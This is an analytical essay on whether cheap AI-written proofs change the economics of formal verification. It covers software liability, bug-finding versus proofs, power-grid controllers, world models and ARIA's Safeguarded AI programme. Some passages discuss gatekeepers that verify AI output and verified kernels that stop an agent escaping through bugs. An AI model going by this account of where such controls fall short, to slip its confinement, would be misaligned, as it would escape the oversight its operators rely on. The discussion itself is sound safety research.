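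The new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defect doesn't have to show that the producer was careless. Compensation covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not a business's lost profits, so the directive should matter more for the software in a car or a medical device than for a booking application. Producers can usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Cheap proofs could weaken this defence for the kinds of bug they expose, but no court has decided such a case yet.

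Common Criteria certification helps sellers because some governments buy only certified products. A proof about the code can't replace the certificate, so it would raise the seller's income only if evaluators accepted it in place of other evidence or if buyers started to ask for it.

### The case for testing and patching

Keles, who researches software testing, made the case for it in *Test, don't (just) verify* (December 2025). He expects AI-written proofs to spread and welcomes them, but thinks their advocates promise too much.

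One of his arguments is that proofs are limited by what people can model. A proof needs a mathematical description of its subject, and experts take years to develop a good one. Nobody has a good model of how fast a program runs on a modern processor, where speed depends on what is in the cache and on the processor's predictions of which instruction comes next. A programmer who wants to know which of two versions is faster on a particular machine can run both.

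Failed tests are also more informative than failed proofs, because a test that finds a counterexample shows that the theorem is false, while a prover may fail simply because it missed the proof. Keles points out that QuickChick, a random-testing tool, is among the three most popular packages for the proof assistant Rocq, which suggests that even people who can write proofs find testing useful.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that outsiders can judge a bug report more easily than a theorem, because anyone can run the program on the reported input and see whether it fails. A theorem is meant to rule out failure on every input, but one mistake in the definitions or the machine model can make it worthless. Readers used to trust projects such as CompCert because experts had reviewed them and built on them for years. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount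 of "formally verified software" by 1,000, which is far more than reviewers can examine. He wants people to name the property they have proved instead of using that phrase.

The stronger economic argument is that finding bugs with AI has become very cheap and needs no specification. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the verification company Galois, reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Nobody is close to a full proof of Firefox. Hill's *Claude found 10,000 critical bugs in a month* reports that about fifty organizations using a preview of Mythos found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first month.

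Bug-finding can also find bugs that simple theorems miss. A *logic bug* is behaviour that breaks the program's unwritten rules, such as letting a customer use a refund twice. It seldom causes a crash, so neither a fuzzer nor a proof that the program never crashes would reveal it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Somebody would have to write down the rules before a proof could rule out the same bugs.

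These arguments seem decisive for the booking application. The firm can have an AI system search all its code for bugs at the same cost as specifying a few functions, and most of the bugs it finds will be worth fixing.

### Where patching falls short

Galois replies that an attacker needs one good bug while a defender has to find them all. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable bugs, the defender removes 95, and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each of the other five. The attacker finds at least one with probability

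1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Removing 95% of the bugs has removed only a third of the danger, so f, the share of losses prevented, can be far lower than the share of bugs found. With 99 bugs removed, the danger falls to 20%, and a good enough bug-finder therefore wins in the end, provided programmers don't keep adding bugs at the same rate.

The argument also weakens the case for narrow proofs. If a theorem rules out memory errors but five exploitable logic bugs remain, the attacker still has a 67% chance of success. A proof helps most when it rules out every way a particular disaster could happen. DeepMind's theorems about Signal are meant to do this for message secrecy, under their stated assumptions.

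Patches take time as well. Hill's article describes fixing bugs, rather than finding them, as the new bottleneck. Anthropic warns in its public record of the vulnerabilities it has reported that a released patch may not be widely installed. Some companies now sell faster patching. Perkins (2026), in *A window into our security processes*, describes a service for Nix packages that sets a deadline for fixing each published vulnerability and shows its progress on a public page. Proving code that is already correct requires no patch. If the proof attempt exposes a bug, however, users have to install the fix like any other.

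Compilers provide the best evidence that proofs prevent bugs that testing would otherwise find. Keles cites a random-testing campaign that found 79 bugs in GCC, 202 in Clang and two in CompCert. Both CompCert bugs were in its parser, which was not yet part of the verified code. He also mentions a study of verified distributed systems, where failures usually came from wrong assumptions about the unverified parts around them.

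Proof and bug-finding overlap more than the break-even condition suggests, because attempts at proof reveal bugs. Category Labs develops software for the Monad blockchain. Its engineers report in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that they began verifying the rules for keeping accounts able to pay their fees when they had only a design document. Within a few weeks they found a bug in the design, before anybody had written the code. Tolmach and Klaus write that a formal model is useful before any proof is finished, since programmers can use it to generate tests and check new versions. Some of the spending on specification would then replace spending on bug-finding, which raises R.

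Theorem is also working on methods between testing and complete proof. If one input in a billion triggers a bug, random testing needs about a billion tries to find it, and a bug ten times rarer needs ten times as many. Theorem describes "fractional proofs", which use reasoning to split the problem into parts and then test the parts, so that a bug ten times rarer adds a fixed amount of computing rather than multiplying it by ten. A buyer who wants fewer bugs but doesn't need a guarantee may prefer a method like this to a complete proof.

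### Why people may not use verified software

Programmers may not use a verified program even if somebody else has paid for it. Firefox adopted HACL*, a verified encryption library, but the style of its machine-generated code was an obstacle, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* The essay also notes that verified code may need different compilers or lack support for some platforms, and that operators of critical infrastructure hesitate to install even security patches. CompCert, a verified C compiler, isn't among the choices in one of the most popular surveys of programmers.

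Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* explains that verification is hard to sell because clients compare a project with everything else they could do with the money, and they want results early. In a traditional proof project, the team proves the theorem the client wanted only at the end, after writing definitions and proving lemmas. AI shortens the wait considerably, and a six-week project that finds bugs in its second week is easier to sell than a four-year one.

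Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, doubts that cheap proofs will matter by themselves. He argues that even if AI could write every proof, working engineers would have to know that proved code is possible and be comfortable enough with it to ask for it. They would also need tools for everything from web browsers to the small computers inside machines. He wants a new programming language to make this possible, but adopting one would bring back the difficulty of switching that held up miTLS.

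Proofs about existing programs, such as DeepMind's work on Signal, avoid much of this. AI also makes it cheaper to fit new code into old systems. Verified Garbage includes an adapter that lets rustls, a Rust library for secure connections, use its routines, so a program built on rustls could switch to them without being rewritten.

### Evidence of use in 2026

Keles wrote in November 2026 that AI had made formal verification mainstream. He pointed to the number of new companies, interest from the leaders of popular coding tools, and commercial work such as Harmonic's verification of C programs and hardware designs. Investors also think there may be a market. &Truth, a company founded early in 2026, raised $70 million in seed funding and plans to check code in many languages and produce proofs that others can inspect (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*).

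Funding and announcements show what people expect to sell, but there is much less evidence that customers choose verified products over unverified ones. Amazon runs verified components in its cloud services, and Microsoft is verifying parts of its encryption library, but both companies began this work before AI could write most of the proofs. Aave's commitment is to future development, and Verified Garbage is still an experiment. The AI-written proofs with the widest reach in 2026 cover Signal and the libraries in OSS-Verify, but AI companies chose that software and paid for the work.

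## Tasks outside software: the price of modelling the world

A program is already a formal object. Its code and the rules of the machine that runs it determine what it can do, so a prover can start from them. The fifth premise, that the tasks that matter can be recast so that a proof checker can judge the result, also has to hold for tasks like planning a treatment or changing prices. These affect patients and customers, and somebody has to describe them mathematically before anyone can prove anything about the effects, which is work that cheaper proofs don't do.

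Software verification needs a model too, but processor designers specify in a published manual what each instruction should do, and no such manual exists for a patient. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, points out that a proof also depends on a match between the formal description and the system in use. The match can be nearly exact for compiled code, but for a patient or a power grid, people have to establish it by measurement, and it holds only within some margin of error.

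### Proposals that rely on cheap proofs

In 2023, Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that powerful AI should be built to provably satisfy requirements that humans specify, and that AI would soon make this feasible by finding the proofs. In a later comment, Omohundro described the goal as designing systems so that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break specified safety criteria. He expects AI to do this quickly and cheaply.

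He wants such assurances for software, cryptography, hardware and "social mechanisms", which should resist manipulation. Modelling gets much harder along that list. Cryptographers already have precise definitions of an attacker. A proof that hardware leaks no signals to a nearby sensor needs some physics, and a proof that nobody can manipulate a social mechanism needs a model of how people respond to manipulation.

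Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the most general version of the proposal. A Guaranteed Safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee with three components:

- The **world model** describes how the AI's surroundings respond to what it does.
- The **safety specification** says which outcomes are acceptable.
- The **verifier** shows that the AI meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model says.

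The guarantee can be a proof that harm never happens or an upper limit on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, but it need not be complete. Where the details are uncertain, the model should, if feasible, err on the side of caution by allowing for more than can really happen.

AI-written proofs make the verifier cheaper. How much that saves depends on what the other two components cost.

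### A controller for a power grid

Suppose an AI system controls the batteries on a small power grid. The grid's alternating current should run at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down, the frequency falls, and the batteries have to make up the missing power. The specification is that the frequency never drops below 49.5 Hz after the loss of any one station.

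The world model needs an equation for the fall. The heavy spinning parts of the generators store energy E, and the grid draws on it when supply is short. If the shortfall is P and the frequency is f, the frequency falls at about

fP/(2E)

hertz per second. Let the largest station supply 1 gigawatt, and let the batteries replace all of it after 1.8 seconds. Treating the rate as constant, the frequency stays at or above 49.5 Hz if

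50 × 1 × 1.8/(2E) ≤ 0.5,

or E ≥ 90 gigawatt-seconds. A proof assistant could check this theorem in an instant.

Suppose the grid's operator believes E is 100 when it is really 80, because fewer heavy generators are running than the records show. The frequency falls to about 49.44 Hz. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about E was false.

The equation is itself an approximation. The frequency falls slightly faster as the generators slow, and at E = 90 a more exact calculation gives 49.4975 Hz, which is just below the limit even though the theorem rules out a breach. Engineers would add a margin, which they can do because they know roughly how wrong the equation is.

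A real grid has many generators and lines, and a neural network might control the batteries, so the proof would be much harder. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of a British research effort described below, suggests using *certificates*, of which the standard example is a Lyapunov function. This function V assigns each state of the grid a number, and

V(next state) < V(current state)

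whenever the grid is away from normal operation. If every dangerous state has a value above some level c, a grid that starts below c can never reach one. Finding a suitable V may be hopeless by hand, but an AI can search for it, and checking a candidate is far easier, as with proofs about programs. But the checker takes the next state from the model, so it can't reveal that the model is wrong.

| Work on the grid controller | Effect of AI-written proofs |
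| --- | --- |
| Finding a certificate | Much cheaper |
| Proving that the control software follows its design | Much cheaper |
| Redoing the proofs when the grid changes | Cheaper, once somebody has updated the model |
| Writing the grid's equations | AI can draft them, but engineers have to check them |
| Measuring E and testing the batteries | No change |
| Choosing the frequency limit and the failures to plan for | No change |
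| Batteries, spare capacity and a backup controller | No change |

Uncertainty about the model can cost more than everything in the first three rows. If the operator can guarantee only that E is at least 80, it might limit the largest station to about 890 megawatts to reduce the damage from a failure. Replacing the other 110 megawatts all year with electricity that costs £20 more per megawatt-hour would cost about £19 million, far more than even a £100,000 proof. Instruments that showed E never fell below 90 would save the whole £19 million, so in this example the operator should pay for measurement before proofs.

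The choice of which failures to plan for matters as much. The theorem does not apply if two large stations fail within a second of each other. Covering that case would take twice the stored energy or batteries that respond in half the time.

Verified control may still be competitive, because its extra cost is only the modelling that a rival without proofs would skip. That cost may be modest for a power grid, because an operator can't learn by causing blackouts and would want equations and measurements even without proofs. For a pricing decision, it could be nearly the whole cost of the model, because a rival can try the new price and see what happens.

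### Objections to modelling the world

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody has the complete rules of physics, chemistry or biology needed to prove what an AI's actions will do in the world outside computers. Even with those rules, people would seldom have enough data about the starting conditions. Structural engineers model forces and estimate tolerances for buildings and bridges, but Dickson thinks Guaranteed Safe AI goes far beyond these methods in hoping for very strong guarantees.

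Biology is the hardest case. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker jokes that proving biological safety would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of the body's RNA does, and some calculations would need quantum chemistry far beyond present methods.

The speaker also makes an economic objection, which is the competitiveness objection applied to modelling instead of proof labour. He broadly supports using AI to write verified tools, but says that offering them instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. A general AI system can draft a treatment plan for any patient in a minute. A company that released only plans with proofs would first need a model of each disease and drug, and until it had those models, a competitor that skipped them would have the market to itself.

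Omohundro answered Dickson in a comment on the essay. He agreed with many of the points but drew a different conclusion, because AI is changing both the threats and the available mathematics. His main reply is that people should *design* systems to be provably safe. A programmer needs only one useful program with a proof that it stops. The halting problem, which sceptics often cite, doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop.

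The reply works well for things people build. An engineer can make the model easier to write by choosing a simpler battery or putting a physical limit on a motor, but nobody can redesign a patient's liver. Omohundro also concedes that the transition to provably safe technology would be very challenging and might involve great hardship and loss of life.

### Partial models

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the demand for complete rules by arguing that the model needs only as much detail as the specification calls for. The grid example supports them. The theorem requires only limits on P, E and the batteries' response time, not details of the fuel's chemistry or the turbines' metal. If each real value stays within its limit, everything the model leaves out is harmless.

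How much of the world a model must cover depends on the specification. Whether the frequency stays above 49.5 Hz depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure. But a new molecule could injure someone through a vast number of processes in many different bodies, and nobody knows which of them a model can leave out. A cautious model could allow for every possible reaction, but then no drug would pass. Dickson's objection therefore seems decisive against general guarantees about biology but much weaker against narrow guarantees about machines.

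Partial models can also support weaker guarantees. For climate or the economy, where the causes are disputed, Ammann suggests verifying consistency instead of correctness. For example, a company's plan might assume higher prices, the same number of sales and unchanged revenue. A checker can show that these assumptions contradict each other, but not how many customers will leave when prices rise.

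### Limits on probability

A guarantee can also state a small probability of harm. Suppose a proof shows that if the model's assumptions hold, the chance of harm in a year is at most δ. If the assumptions fail with a probability of at most ε, the total chance is at most

δ + ε.

If δ is one in a million and ε is one in a hundred, the total is still about one in a hundred, and a better proof can reduce only δ.

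Reducing ε takes evidence about the world. If n independent trials produce no violation of the assumptions, one can be 95% confident that the chance of a violation per trial is below about 3/n. Getting this bound below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials. If each trial is the loss of a large power station, a grid with ten such losses a year would need 300 years to provide them.

Engineers can do better by testing the parts. A laboratory can switch a battery on thousands of times in a few weeks, and physics limits how much energy a generator of a given weight and speed can store. But somebody then has to justify combining the results. Batteries that fail independently in the laboratory may all fail together during a heatwave, and an attacker would look for the conditions that the trials missed.

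For medicine, Ammann gives the example of a specification that bounds the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. A doctor would find this more useful than an absolute limit, because an untreated patient may also die. But it takes more work, because the untreated patient has to be modelled too.

### Models that AI builds from data

If AI can write proofs, it may also be able to write the models the proofs rely on. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their surroundings while building a simpler symbolic version of what they have learned. A verifier works on the symbolic version. The paper cites research in which the error from this simplification was measurable, so a proof could allow for it.

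Suppose a learned model of the invented grid predicts that the frequency will fall by 0.25 Hz per second, and the true rate never exceeds the prediction by more than 0.02 Hz per second. The proof can use a rate of 0.27 Hz per second, which gives a fall of 0.486 Hz in 1.8 seconds and meets the specification. If the error could be 0.03 Hz per second, the fall could reach 0.504 Hz and the proof would fail. A more accurate model is worth paying for whenever the allowance for error determines whether the proof succeeds.

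The weakness is that people measure a model's error on data they already have. Yu's review of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a model is safe to act on. Errors can enter through faulty sensors, missing memory or the way the system evaluates its plans, and later updates can preserve them. An AI that searches for the plan with the best predicted result will tend to pick plans that the model is too optimistic about. A model that is right 99% of the time on ordinary data may be wrong much more often about those plans.

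A system can compare new observations with the model while it runs and switch to the proved fallback controller described earlier when they disagree. This limits the damage from a bad model if the system detects the disagreement early enough. On the grid, it may have less than two seconds to do so. AI will probably make models much cheaper to draft and revise, but sensors and experiments will remain a large part of their cost.

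### What the Safeguarded AI programme changed

Of the funders considered here, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run the largest test of these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that releases the AI's output only after verifying it.

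By May 2026, Ammann, the programme's director, had described two changes. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained its own models, because general AI systems had improved faster than it expected, and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and verification. ARIA also came to think that timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely, so it turned instead to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

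ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announcement presents the change as a response to AI's rapid advance. At the same time, David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, became its technical adviser and Ammann took over as director.

One group of tooling projects aims to produce a common mathematical language for modelling systems that mix computer programs, physical motion and chance. Ammann compares this aim to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most business databases. Another project is a database for AI agents that can require a proof before it accepts a new entry. Other projects would help people state what they want, find hidden assumptions in a specification, or agree as a group on acceptable risks. Tooling had all its funding by May 2026, but Ammann describes most of these tools as aims, along with applications such as balancing energy grids and designing clinical trials.

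ARIA's spending fits the view that when proofs are cheap, the model is the main expense. ARIA put the money into tools for describing systems once general AI systems could do the work intended for specially trained ones. It looks for applications with benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, which would justify expensive models. One good grid model could also serve many controllers and planning tools.

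The first applications, however, are in software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity proposals opened on May 20. One project it funded, Keystone, is building verified software for running language models for many customers at once. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* explains that failing to isolate customers who share a graphics processor could be very serious. Ammann says the programme is starting with cybersecurity because AI has made attacks more urgent and proofs more practical, which doesn't imply that physical modelling failed. Still, the programme will first test cheap proofs in the area where models cost the least to build.

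Proofs about software can still protect a physical machine. In HACMS, an American defence research programme, verified components including the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real vehicles, among them a crewed helicopter. The seL4 theorem concerned only the kernel, so proving it required no model of the air around the rotor, and it did not guarantee that the helicopter would fly safely.

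### Expert opinion, compilers and chips

Experts have been unusually divided over how much verification can do for AI safety. In *Expert Survey* (2025), 12 specialists rated research on "verifiable and robust AI architectures". Their scores had a variance of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 for oversight and monitoring of AI agents. The architectures category is broader than formal proof, and the survey came before AI systems could verify whole programs.

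In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey that asked experts in formal methods about importance and tractability. Irving's own forecast concerns verified compilers, kernels and chips, and includes a caveat about AI-written specifications. AI systems have written weak specifications for much smaller programs, which suggests that the caveat matters.

Compilers, kernels and chip designs already have formal descriptions, so verifying them avoids most of the modelling work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes an early example. One person using consumer AI subscriptions took five weeks to build a system that runs from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, with each layer verified to a stated degree. Earlier verified systems of this kind took expert teams years. The author is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't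 claim that others could repeat the result.

Formal verification could help make AI safer without a model of the whole world. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that verifying only the parts of a computer system that people can formally define would still substantially reduce the ways an AI agent could exploit it. An agent confined by a verified kernel can't escape through a bug that the theorem rules out. It can still give a doctor bad advice about a patient, because the theorem covers only the computer.

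Even for a chip, a proof covers only the design. It shows that the circuit computes the right answer if each component behaves as modelled, but heat, manufacturing defects and stray radiation can make a real component behave differently. Chipmakers already spend heavily on testing finished chips for such faults, and a cheaper proof of the design doesn't reduce that cost.
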